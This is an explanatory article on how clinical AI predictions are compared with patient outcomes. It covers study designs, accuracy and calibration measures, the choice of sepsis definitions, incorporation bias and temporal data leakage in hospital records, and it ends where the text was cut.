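# How clinical AI predictions are compared with observed patient outcomes, retrospectively and prospectively

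## What is being compared, and the main study designs

A clinical AI model is a computer program that takes information about a patient and returns a prediction, such as that the patient has pneumonia or has a 12% chance of dying within a month. Before doctors and hospitals rely on a model, they want to know how accurate its predictions are. The usual way to find out is to compare the model's predictions for a group of patients with what happened to those patients or what their physicians concluded. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as the outcome and in making sure the model had no access to it.

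Testing diagnostic computers on solved cases is an idea nearly as old as medical computing. Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, described how a computer might reach a diagnosis. Forty years later Fieschi and Gouvernet, in *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, summarised the method as three steps: use logic to list the diseases that fit the symptoms, use probability to rank them, then choose the action with the highest expected benefit. The probabilities could come from past patients with known diagnoses. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, credit Ledley and Lusted with also making solved cases the test for diagnostic computers, a standard that held for more than six decades.

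The most common source of solved cases has been the clinicopathological conferences in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are write-ups of difficult cases with a known final diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues gave 143 of them to o1-preview, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced. The model's suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases, and a diagnosis that was at least very close or potentially helpful in 97.9%. The researchers concluded from results like these that most such benchmarks are now too easy for language models.

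Solved cases were always a slightly artificial test, though, because clinicians select and tidy them before a computer processes them. Brodeur and colleagues warn that a model may do worse on the messy data of an ordinary hospital. Ledley and Lusted (1959) acknowledged in a companion paper, *The Use of Electronic Computers to Aid in Medical Diagnosis*, that much work remained in trying the methods "under practical conditions". The comparison needs more careful design when it uses real patients and their actual records.

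### The parts of a comparison

In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman walks into an emergency room at 2:10 p.m., short of breath. A triage nurse, who decides how soon she needs a doctor, records her age, complaint, pulse and blood pressure. At 2:20 p.m., a model receives these entries and estimates a 30% probability of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. At 5:00 p.m., a CT scan shows the clot. She goes home after four days and returns for a follow-up visit six weeks later.

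The nurse's entries are the input data, and the 30% is the output. Other models return a yes-or-no flag, and language models often produce a ranked list of diagnoses. The index time is twenty past two, when the model makes its prediction or is supposed to make it. A fair test uses only information available by then, so it excludes the CT report, even though the report may be in the same electronic record. The reference standard is whatever the researchers score the prediction against, which may be a test result, a later event, a final diagnosis or an expert verdict. Here it could be the CT scan. The wait between the index time and the reference standard is under three hours if the scan is sufficient as the reference standard, and six weeks if the researchers also want to know whether the follow-up doctor revised the diagnosis.

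Brodeur and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the procedure. The researchers picked patients at random from two weeks of admissions and set three index times: triage, the emergency physician's evaluation, and admission to a ward or intensive care. For each index time, they took the data that staff had entered in the health record at that stage. To set the reference standard, two physicians read the entire record, including follow-up visits, independently wrote down the final diagnosis, and settled their disagreements in person. OpenAI's models o1 and GPT-4o, and two other physicians, each produced up to five possible diagnoses per patient at each stage.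 The two physicians who had set the final diagnoses graded these lists without knowing which came from a model.

In the published analysis of 76 cases, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1% of patients at triage, 72.4% at the emergency physician's evaluation and 81.6% at admission. One physician scored 55.3%, 61.8% and 78.9%, and the other 50.0%, 52.6% and 69.7%. The patients and the reference standard were the same at all three points, so o1's gain of more than 14 percentage points came only from moving the index time later. An accuracy figure is therefore very hard to interpret without its index time.

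The time allowed before the outcome is recorded matters just as much. *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance* (Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson, 2015), a Swedish study that involved no AI, compared the preliminary diagnoses of 3,073 patients with acute abdominal pain against their final diagnoses at least one year later. The preliminary diagnosis was correct in 54% of patients, so a model scored against those diagnoses would have been compared with a wrong diagnosis for nearly half of them.

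A predicted risk of 30% can refer to a condition the patient may already have or to an event that may happen later. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for studies of prediction models, calls models that make the first kind of prediction diagnostic and those that make the second kind prognostic. A diagnostic model might estimate the chance that a woman has a clot in her lung, and a prognostic model the chance that she will need intensive care within 24 hours. If she has a clot, it is already there when the model makes its prediction, even though doctors only find out later. The intensive care stay has not happened yet, and a doctor who acts quickly may prevent it, which makes a sensible warning look like a false alarm.

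### The basic measures

One patient's outcome cannot show whether a 30% risk estimate was good. Researchers need a few hundred patients and a way of counting their results. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They applied it to 894 women and counted a woman as high risk if her estimated probability was 10% or more.

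| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| High risk (10% or more) | 414 | 164 |
| Low risk (under 10%) | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flagged (414 of 434, or 95%). Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model did not flag (296 of 460, or 64%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome (414 of 578, or 72%).

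Sensitivity and PPV are easy to mix up because both have the same 414 patients in the numerator. Sensitivity divides them by all the patients who had the outcome, while PPV divides them by all the patients who were flagged. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, nobody knows the outcome at prediction time. The doctor standing next to the breathless woman knows that she was flagged but not what her outcome will be, so PPV is the more useful number for that doctor.

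All three figures change if the researchers move the 10% threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives a hundred patients a 30% risk each, about thirty of them should have the outcome. ADNEX did less well on calibration, with 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities predicted. A model can rank patients well and still greatly overestimate or underestimate their risk. Van Calster and colleagues give the extreme example of dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The AUROC would not change, but clinicians following the model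 would then advise even women at very high risk against advanced surgery.

### The main designs

Researchers use the same measures in every study design, but what the results mean depends heavily on the design. The breathless woman could be a patient in any of the following types of study.

Most studies begin with a retrospective evaluation, which means running a model on the records of patients whose care is already over. Suppose a patient came in three years ago and had a scan. Researchers kept her record, along with a few thousand others, out of the model's training data. They now run the model on her triage entries and compare its prediction with the scan result. Van Calster and colleagues call this internal validation when the held-out records come from the same population as the training data. It tests whether the model predicts well for patients like those it was trained on. Researchers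 can do it quickly, on many patients, without affecting anyone's care.

Temporal and external validation also use old records, but from a later period or another hospital, to test whether the model still performs well there. Van Calster and colleagues count a later period as one form of external validation. The ADNEX figures above come from a test of this type. Its developers built the model on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the 894 women joined between 2015 and 2019. The model ranked this newer group well but gave probabilities that were too low, a problem that testing in a new time or place can reveal.

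"Validation" is an ambiguous term, because in machine learning "validation data" can mean the data developers use to tune a model before any final test. Collins and colleagues prefer "evaluation" for that reason, and add that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model". A good result applies to the place and period in which the model was tested.

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, researchers run a fixed model on current patients in real time, but clinicians do not see its output. The model produces its 30% while the woman is in the waiting room, and the number is saved to a file. This shows researchers whether the model works on data as they arrive in that hospital, including any delays and gaps. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how researchers test clinical AI after building it, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) note that a silent trial cannot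 establish the full effects of clinicians and the model working together, because the clinicians never see its predictions.

In a live study, clinicians or patients see the model's output and may act on it. For example, a doctor who sees a prediction of 30% might order a scan sooner. A live study without a control group shows how people use the model in ordinary work and which problems come up. It can't show whether the model made a difference, because nobody knows when the doctor would have ordered the scan without it. El Arab and colleagues found that direct evidence from live monitoring was sparse and weighted towards radiology. Only eighteen studies of any kind met their criteria.

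A randomised trial tests whether using a model changes care or health compared with not using it, rather than whether its predictions are accurate. Researchers randomly assign patients, doctors or wards to get the model or not, then compare the groups. The first TRIPOD guideline, *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (2015), treated such "impact studies" as a separate kind of research and left them out of its scope. This separation makes sense because a model may detect lung clots very well and still not help patients if their doctors had already suspected the clots.

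Different study designs now have different reporting checklists. Collins and colleagues list TRIPOD+AI for developing or evaluating a prediction model, DECIDE-AI for early clinical evaluation of decision support systems, and CONSORT-AI for trial reports. Readers can often identify a paper's design faster from the checklist it follows than from its title.

### What "retrospective" and "prospective" can mean

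Titles don't reliably show whether a study is retrospective or prospective, because both words have more than one meaning. "Retrospective" can mean that the data are old, that somebody ran the model after the outcomes occurred, or both. Usually both are true. But if a hospital ran a model all last year without showing clinicians its scores, and researchers now match those stored scores with the patients' outcomes, the analysis is retrospective even though the model made its predictions before the outcomes occurred. Those predictions are much better evidence than scores computed last week from last year's records.

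The word "prospective" is more ambiguous. The Swedish hospital in the abdominal pain study registered its patients prospectively between 1997 and 2000, on a structured form. A study that ran a new model on that registry tomorrow could truthfully mention prospectively collected data in its title, although the last outcome was recorded more than twenty years ago. Prospective collection is an advantage because staff record the same items for every patient before they know the outcomes. But the term describes only how the data were collected, not when the model ran or whether it could have produced its answer in time to be useful.

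Some descriptions of the Boston emergency room test misstate its design. Brodeur and colleagues reasonably call it a "real-world study", because the patients and their untidy records were real. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* placed it "in a live clinical setting". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release that gave a similar impression. He pointed out that the task was to give a blinded second opinion and did not involve real-time decisions or patient management. He is right about the design, since the researchers took the data from the health record and gave them to the models. In the terms used here, the test was a retrospective evaluation with physicians as the comparison.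 Brodeur and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept and call for prospective trials.

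## Stating the claim and choosing the outcome to check against

Before researchers run a model on any records, they should write down what they expect it to do, in enough detail that the results could prove them wrong. For example, many hospitals use models to warn of sepsis, which is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's harmful response to an infection. The claim "the model predicts sepsis" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which patients it covers, when the model makes its prediction, how far ahead the prediction reaches, or how researchers will decide afterwards who had sepsis.

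### Writing the claim

A testable claim for a hypothetical sepsis model might be that, among adults who come to a hospital's emergency department, a score of 30 or more at any time before a doctor orders antibiotics identifies at least 60% of the patients who will meet the Sepsis-3 criteria (a widely used definition) within the next 24 hours. The claim might also include that at least one alert in five is correct, and that the alerts come before doctors' first orders for sepsis so that nurses can take blood samples sooner.

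Changing any part of the claim, such as which patients it covers, can change the result substantially. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the hospital software company Epic Systems released in 2022. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. They collected scores from 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 at the University of Michigan and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland.

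The period in which the outcome is counted matters even more. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, 25% of the patients who reached the alert threshold later developed sepsis during their stay, but only 4% of individual scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours. The event used to time the alerts has a smaller effect. At MetroHealth, correct alerts came a median of 4.2 hours before patients met the definition of sepsis and 3.2 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis).

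How accurate a prediction needs to be depends on the decision it informs. At a positive predictive value of 25%, three of every four alerts are false. That may be acceptable if an alert sends a nurse to look at the patient, but much less so if it leads straight to antibiotics.

### What to fix in advance

The threshold is the easiest thing to adjust after the fact. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of studies on a blood marker for sepsis in newborns, found that 16 of 18 studies had picked their thresholds after seeing the results. A threshold chosen this way is fitted to that study's patients, so the next study is less likely to find the same accuracy. Borrowing a threshold from another hospital doesn't solve the problem. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. It is safer to set the threshold using a hospital's older records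 and then keep it fixed.

The meaning of a result can depend on which patients were excluded. Epic advises ignoring the model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because early scores vary a lot. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. They disclosed this exclusion, which removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The 60% sensitivity there applies to the remaining cases, so the model detected about 42% of all the sepsis cases.

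The claim also needs to specify the model version. In the same study, the first version of the Epic model had an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.84, so a claim about "the Epic Sepsis Model" with no version number could refer to either of two quite different programs. Language model versions are harder to identify, because a company can change the model without changing its name. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, ask researchers to report the name, version, last training date, prompts and settings, and, for closed models, the date they ran the model.

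The last part to specify is the analysis, which includes the main measure of accuracy, the number of patients, the subgroups and the handling of missing data. All of this belongs in a dated protocol, ideally in a public register, before anyone links predictions to outcomes. Collins and colleagues ask researchers to say where readers can find the protocol and registration, or to state that they had neither.

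### Which guideline fits which study

| Study | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Building or testing a prediction model, on old records or in a silent trial | TRIPOD+AI |
| Building or testing a large language model | TRIPOD-LLM |
| Measuring the diagnostic accuracy of an AI-based test | STARD-AI |
| Early use of a decision support system by clinicians | DECIDE-AI |
| Reporting a clinical trial of an AI tool | CONSORT-AI (SPIRIT-AI for the trial's protocol) |
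| Judging somebody else's prediction study | PROBAST+AI |

A diagnostic model can fall under both TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI. STARD-AI is the more natural choice when the model works like a laboratory test, with a positive or negative result. It grew out of STARD, an older guideline for diagnostic tests in general. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* gives STARD's narrower definition of "prospective", which is that the researchers planned the data collection before anyone performed the test or the reference standard.

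*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is for judging a study's quality, while the others are for reporting what researchers did. A badly designed study can follow a reporting guideline perfectly. *PROBAST+AI* has 18 questions for studies that test an existing model, and two of them bear directly on the choice of outcome and inputs. One is whether the inputs were available when clinicians would use the model. The other is whether the people who determined the outcome did so without using or knowing the input data.

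Few tools do this second job. *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* (Cabello, Ruiz Garcia and colleagues) found 46 tools, of which 26 were reporting guides and two assessed risk of bias. A separate review, *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026), found that only 11.4% of frameworks both required testing on independent outside data and took account of study design.

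### Kinds of reference standard

Death is the outcome least likely to be recorded wrongly, but researchers still have to choose where and over what period to count it. Across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, 1,631 visits ended with a death in hospital, and 2,474 deaths occurred within 30 days. A patient who goes home or to a hospice to die counts as a survivor on the first measure. Death is also a poor check on a diagnosis, because patients can have the disease and survive. About nine in ten of the patients with sepsis in that study left hospital alive.

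A laboratory or pathology result is closer to the disease, but it exists only for patients who were tested, and specialists can disagree about the same tissue slide. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) suggest using the consensus of several pathologists, adding tests such as molecular assays, or linking the slide to the patient's later outcome. They also note that definitions of tumour grades keep changing, so an old label may not match the one a pathologist would give today.

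When a study includes hundreds of thousands of patients, researchers usually identify the outcome with a rule that a computer can apply to the records. Wong and colleagues used a rule based on Sepsis-3. Under this rule, a patient has a suspected infection if staff order a culture of a body fluid and give at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it. The patient has sepsis if organ function also worsens around that time by at least two points on SOFA, a scale covering six organ systems. The rule treats every record alike and takes almost no effort to run. But it depends entirely on what staff ordered and recorded, and other reasonable rules identify different patients.

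Discharge diagnoses and billing codes are even easier to obtain, but coding habits change. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from the first Epic model. That study identified sepsis patients by their billing codes. The alerts may have made staff more aware of sepsis and led them to diagnose milder cases, which would have lowered the death rate even if no patient had done better.

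An expert panel can weigh everything in the record, as the two physicians in the Boston emergency study did. This is slow, and the organisers must decide whether the panel sees the result of the method under test. The protocol for *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, a comparison of two kinds of bowel scan, explains that a panel that sees the scans may give them too much weight, but one that doesn't may get the diagnosis wrong. A panel could give one verdict before seeing the scans and another afterwards, but the METRIC team judged this impractical for a large study. Panels also have to classify uncertain cases as either having the disease or not. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Dichotomization of the reference standard*, argue from simulations that this can bias the estimate of the test's accuracy, because an uncertain case then counts as much as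 a clear one.

The treating physician's decision, such as whether to operate or admit, is in nearly every record, so it is a convenient outcome to check against. But a model that matches it agrees with physicians, which is useful only to the extent that they were right. The decision may also be based on the test that researchers are evaluating. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study on whether X-rays and CT scans can detect a blockage in a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the decision to operate on the shunt, and clinicians often rely on such images when deciding whether to operate.

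### When the outcome contains the inputs

The shunt study is an example of incorporation bias, in which the test being evaluated is part of the reference standard. The test then looks more accurate than it is, because researchers are partly comparing it with itself. Ten of the 18 studies of newborns compared the new marker with an older blood test that was part of the reference standard, which gave the older test an unfair advantage.

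With prediction models, the overlap usually comes through the inputs. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023) demonstrated this in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, using records from 620 intensive care patients in Mannheim, Germany. They began with the liver part of the SOFA scale, which depends only on the blood bilirubin level. A simple statistical model without bilirubin explained 26% of the variation in the liver score. With bilirubin, it explained 100% and the other inputs contributed nothing more, because the model had recovered the score's definition.

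They then did the same for Sepsis-3, where adding "suspected infection" to the inputs raised the fit from 6% to 98%. Nearly all of these very sick patients who had a suspected infection already had poor organ function, so that one input almost determined the label.

Such a model scores very well on test data labelled the same way but can fail badly elsewhere. Hagmann and colleagues trained a neural network on 43 inputs, including bilirubin, and it predicted the liver score with 97% accuracy. When they withheld bilirubin at test time, the network predicted a score of zero for 99.7% of the measurements, and its accuracy fell to about that of always guessing zero. Much the same problem would arise in a hospital when a patient's bilirubin hasn't been measured yet.

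An outcome can depend on clinicians' suspicion even if its definition includes none of the model's inputs. Under the Sepsis-3 rule, a patient whose doctors never order a culture or antibiotics is not counted as having sepsis, however ill she is. A patient treated for a suspected infection that she turns out not to have can meet the criteria if her organs are failing for another reason. A model can therefore score well by detecting that doctors suspect an infection. The first Epic model had antibiotics among its inputs, and Wong and colleagues name this as one possible reason for its poor results.

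One alternative is to ask doctors directly. For *Ensembling Neural Networks for Improved Prediction and Privacy* (2022), senior intensive care physicians rated each patient in a daily questionnaire, on a five-point scale from "neither" to septic shock. In *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (2019), models trained and tested on clinicians' labels reached an AUROC of at most 0.817. Using clinicians' labels removes the mechanical overlap, but some overlap remains because the clinicians would have looked at many of the same measurements that the models use before choosing a label.

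### One model and three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues measured how much the choice of outcome definition matters. They tested the second Epic model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. They first trained it on about 250,000 local visits from early 2023, with Sepsis-3 as the outcome, then ran it on adult patients in a silent trial from March to August 2024. They excluded stays of under an hour and labelled each of the remaining 198,494 visits by three definitions.

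| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Research and model building | US hospital quality reporting | Public health surveillance |
| What marks the onset | Culture or antibiotics | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction |
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
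| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median lead time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises PPV (which data scientists call precision) across all possible thresholds. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, yet its alerts were right most often under Sepsis-3. The reason is that AUROC doesn't depend on how common the outcome is, while PPV does:

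PPV = (sensitivity × incidence) ÷ (sensitivity × incidence + false-positive rate × (1 − incidence))

Under Sepsis-3, the balanced threshold caught 82.4% of the sepsis cases and also flagged 19.3% of the patients without sepsis. This produced about 4,800 correct alerts and 37,200 false ones, for a PPV of 11.4%. If the model had performed exactly as well under SEP-1, which has only 2,366 cases to find, it would have produced about 1,950 correct alerts and 37,900 false ones, for a PPV of 4.9%. The model ranked patients better under SEP-1, which raised its actual PPV to 6.8%. To reach 11.4% at the same sensitivity, it would have had to cut its false-positive rate from 19.3% to under 8%.

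Incidence only partly explains the differences in PPV, since the Adult Sepsis Event was more common than SEP-1 sepsis but had the lowest PPV. The model ranked patients less well under that definition. One way to separate the effects of incidence and ranking is to divide each AUPRC by the incidence, which is the AUPRC of a model that guesses at random. The model's AUPRC was about 13 times that of random guessing under SEP-1, 8 times under Sepsis-3 and 6 times under the Adult Sepsis Event.

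Dutta and colleagues did not test why SEP-1 gave the best ranking. A plausible reason is that SEP-1 uses signs of inflammation, such as a fast pulse or a fever, and the model receives the same vital signs as inputs. This would be a mild form of incorporation bias.

The mix of patients affected the results as much as the definition of sepsis did. About 68% of the visits were emergency visits that ended without admission, and most of those patients were easy to recognise as free of sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. Sepsis was more common in this group, at 10%, and the PPV rose to 19.5% at the group's own balanced threshold. The headline figures for the same scores would therefore have been quite different depending on whether the claim was about all adult visits or only admitted patients.

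Dutta and colleagues also tested the model using only predictions made before the first sepsis-related order, to check whether it was just reflecting doctors' suspicions. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they used only predictions from before the first culture or antibiotic order, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only those from before the first lactate test. They conclude that there was no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, which fits the first result better than the second.

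None of the three definitions is simply the correct one. Dutta and colleagues note that, compared with physicians' review of records, the Sepsis-3 infection criteria catch more true cases than the Adult Sepsis Event criteria but also include more false ones. A hospital that wants to treat sepsis earlier would need to know which of these patients its doctors would have wanted to treat earlier, and the most direct way to find out is to have physicians read a good sample of the records. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 records to check their database queries and outcome definitions.

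## Rebuilding what was known when the prediction was made

Once researchers have settled the claim and the outcome, they have to give the model each patient's record as it stood at the index time. Hospital databases make this difficult. Staff use them for treatment and billing, so a database often keeps only the latest version of an entry and files it under the time it describes. Researchers who include everything dated before the index time can give the model test results, corrections and diagnoses that nobody had yet. This error, called leakage, makes a model look more accurate than it could be in use.

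### When something happened and when it reached the record

In the invented example, the model ran at 2:20 p.m., ten minutes after the breathless woman walked in. A few years later, her record might contain these entries:

| Entry | Time it describes | Time it reached the record | Available at 2:20 p.m.? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse and blood pressure | 2:10 p.m. | 2:12 p.m. | Yes |
| Weight of 58 kg, a typing error | 2:10 p.m. | 2:12 p.m. | Yes |
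| Weight corrected to 85 kg | 2:10 p.m. | 4:30 p.m. | No |
| Blood test for clotting | 2:15 p.m. | 3:05 p.m. | No |
| Doctor's first note | 2:18 p.m. | 6:40 p.m. | No |
| Code for pulmonary embolism | The whole stay | Nine days after she went home | No |

Filtering by the second column would include the corrected weight, the clotting test and the doctor's note, which by 6:40 p.m. could mention the CT scan. Filtering by the third column leaves only what the nurse typed at triage. A fair test gives the model the original, wrong weight, if the database still has it, because the model would have received that figure on the day.

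A fair test therefore applies two conditions to every entry *e* at index time τ:

t_event(e) ≤ τ and t_available(e) ≤ τ

*EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns hospital records into timelines and applies this rule. The paper demonstrates it on MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Staff took one patient's blood about 40 hours after admission, and the thyroid and vitamin B12 results reached the record 8 hours later. With an index time of 44 hours, the software withholds both results. Another patient's lung fluid result is recorded as arriving two months after the sample was taken. A gap that long may come from a later edit rather than a slow test, but the timestamp alone isn't enough to tell.

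Delays like these are normal. In the small public sample of MIMIC-IV, 71% of timed events reached the record after they happened. Two published conversions of this sample into standard research formats had no separate field for when an event reached the record, so a researcher using either one could not apply the second condition directly.

### Rebuilding the record

Researchers first fix the index time with a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as ten minutes after triage or 6 a.m. every day. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common mistake, in which the records of patients with sepsis run from admission to the onset of sepsis, while other patients' records run to the end of their stay. A model can then tell the two groups apart by the time since admission, or by events that tend to happen near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator.

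The next step is to find out what each timestamp means, usually by asking clinicians and the hospital's IT staff. The time on a laboratory result could be when a doctor ordered the test, a nurse took the sample or the laboratory released the result. Only the release time is useful for the second condition.

Some entries have no arrival time. Yang, Wang and colleagues assume that such an entry arrived when the event happened, and flag the assumption so that other researchers can leave the entry out. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, were more cautious when they replayed 96 heart patients' hospital stays day by day. If they were unsure when staff had learned something, they gave it to the model on the latest plausible day. Their mistakes therefore tend to withhold information from the model, which may make it look slightly worse than it is. That is the safer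 error in a test that a hospital might use to justify buying the model.

Fields that staff overwrite are harder to rebuild, because the old value may no longer exist. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) tested whether models could predict which cancer trials would stop early, using ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials. When a trial ends, the register replaces the planned number of patients with the number who actually joined, which is usually lower if the trial stopped early. The actual number divided by the planned number predicted completion with an AUROC of 0.755, while the planned number alone scored 0.455, slightly worse than chance. Fezzi could check this because the register keeps every old version of each record. Few hospital databases do, so researchers may have to drop the field instead. *Machine learning model to predict mental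 health crises from electronic health records* excluded undated details that can change over time, such as marital status.

A field can also summarise the whole stay. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), researchers audited their own earlier model, which predicted, 48 hours into intensive care, whether a patient would die. One of its inputs was the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. The researchers removed it and replaced all their earlier results.

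Free-text notes need the most care. A doctor may open a note and finish it hours later, so some of the text may be newer than the note's start time. Researchers usually drop discharge summaries and filter the other notes by time, but *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) warns that this is not enough, because notes often describe plans before staff carry them out. If a doctor writes on Monday that a patient can probably go home on Tuesday, a model that reads the note can predict Tuesday's discharge. The note was available when the prediction was made, but the prediction adds little to what the doctor had already written.

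The hospital's software must also collect and prepare a current patient's data in the same way as the researchers did for the test, as Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*. A correction that relies on someone knowing about an old database fault may be hard to reproduce for a current patient. They also advise setting the test patients aside before cleaning the data. Otherwise a figure calculated from everyone, such as an average used to fill in missing values, carries information from the test patients into the training data.

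### Diagnosis codes written after discharge

Diagnosis codes are probably the best-documented source of leakage. Hospitals use these codes, which come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), largely for billing. In MIMIC-IV, trained staff assign them after reading the signed notes, but the database stores them with the admission and without a time, so they appear to have been available throughout the stay.

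*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors diagnose appendicitis, and over the next several days he goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest and dies. On the first day, the record contains only the pain, while the final list of codes also includes the appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest.

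To test how much this list reveals, they trained three standard models to predict death in hospital from the codes alone, using records of 180,640 patients. The models had AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used many other inputs from the same database. The strongest predictors in one of them included codes for brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care, so its high AUROC does not make it useful for predicting death in practice.

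To see how common the practice was, they then examined 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III, starting with those most cited per year. Ninety-two predicted something that happened during the same hospital stay, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used that stay's diagnosis codes as inputs, although according to the documentation of both databases, the codes are assigned after discharge. Ramadan and colleagues did not rerun the 37 models without the codes, so how much the codes improved each model is unknown, and a model with many other inputs may have gained less than the codes-only models suggest. They also did not look at studies of private hospital data. They suspect that the problem is at least as common there, but acknowledge that they have no evidence.

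Keeping only the diagnosis codes that US hospitals mark as present on admission does not limit the record to what was known when the prediction was made. Staff add the mark after they assign the code, and it shows that the patient had the condition on arrival, not that anybody knew about it then. A woman who arrives with an undiagnosed clot would have "pulmonary embolism, present on admission" in her record, which is the diagnosis the model is supposed to work out. Codes from earlier stays are safer, although disputes with insurers can change those as well. Another option is a problem list with the time of each entry, but MIMIC does not include one.

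Leakage in training can also make a model worse. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained one model on records in which diagnoses appeared too early and another on correctly timed records, then tested both on a proxy for death.

| Training records | Test records | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses too early | Diagnoses too early | 0.965 |
| Diagnoses too early | Correctly timed | 0.642 |
| Correctly timed | Correctly timed | 0.829 |

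The model with the highest published AUROC performed worst under realistic conditions, so a hospital choosing by that score would have picked the wrong model. The model had presumably learned to depend on diagnoses that weren't available when it made its predictions.

### Inputs that carry clinicians' suspicion

An entry recorded before a prediction was made can still give a misleading idea of what the model adds. If a sepsis model raises its estimate just after a doctor orders antibiotics, there is no leakage, because the order was already in the record. But the higher estimate may only reflect the doctor's suspicion of sepsis.

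Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, argue that researchers should treat a model's reliance on clinicians' judgement separately from leakage, because checking timestamps won't find it. Whether this reliance matters depends on what the model is claimed to do. A model that forecasts how many intensive care beds a hospital will need tomorrow can use antibiotic orders freely, but one that is supposed to warn doctors before they suspect sepsis can't rely on them. Hospital records also contain a lot of this judgement. The paper cites a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models with only administrative data and records of staff activity, and no vital signs, laboratory results or notes, performed nearly as well as published models with the full record.

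Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect for the first Epic Sepsis Model. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical center between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had recognised possible sepsis. They then scored the model three times, each time on fewer of its predictions.

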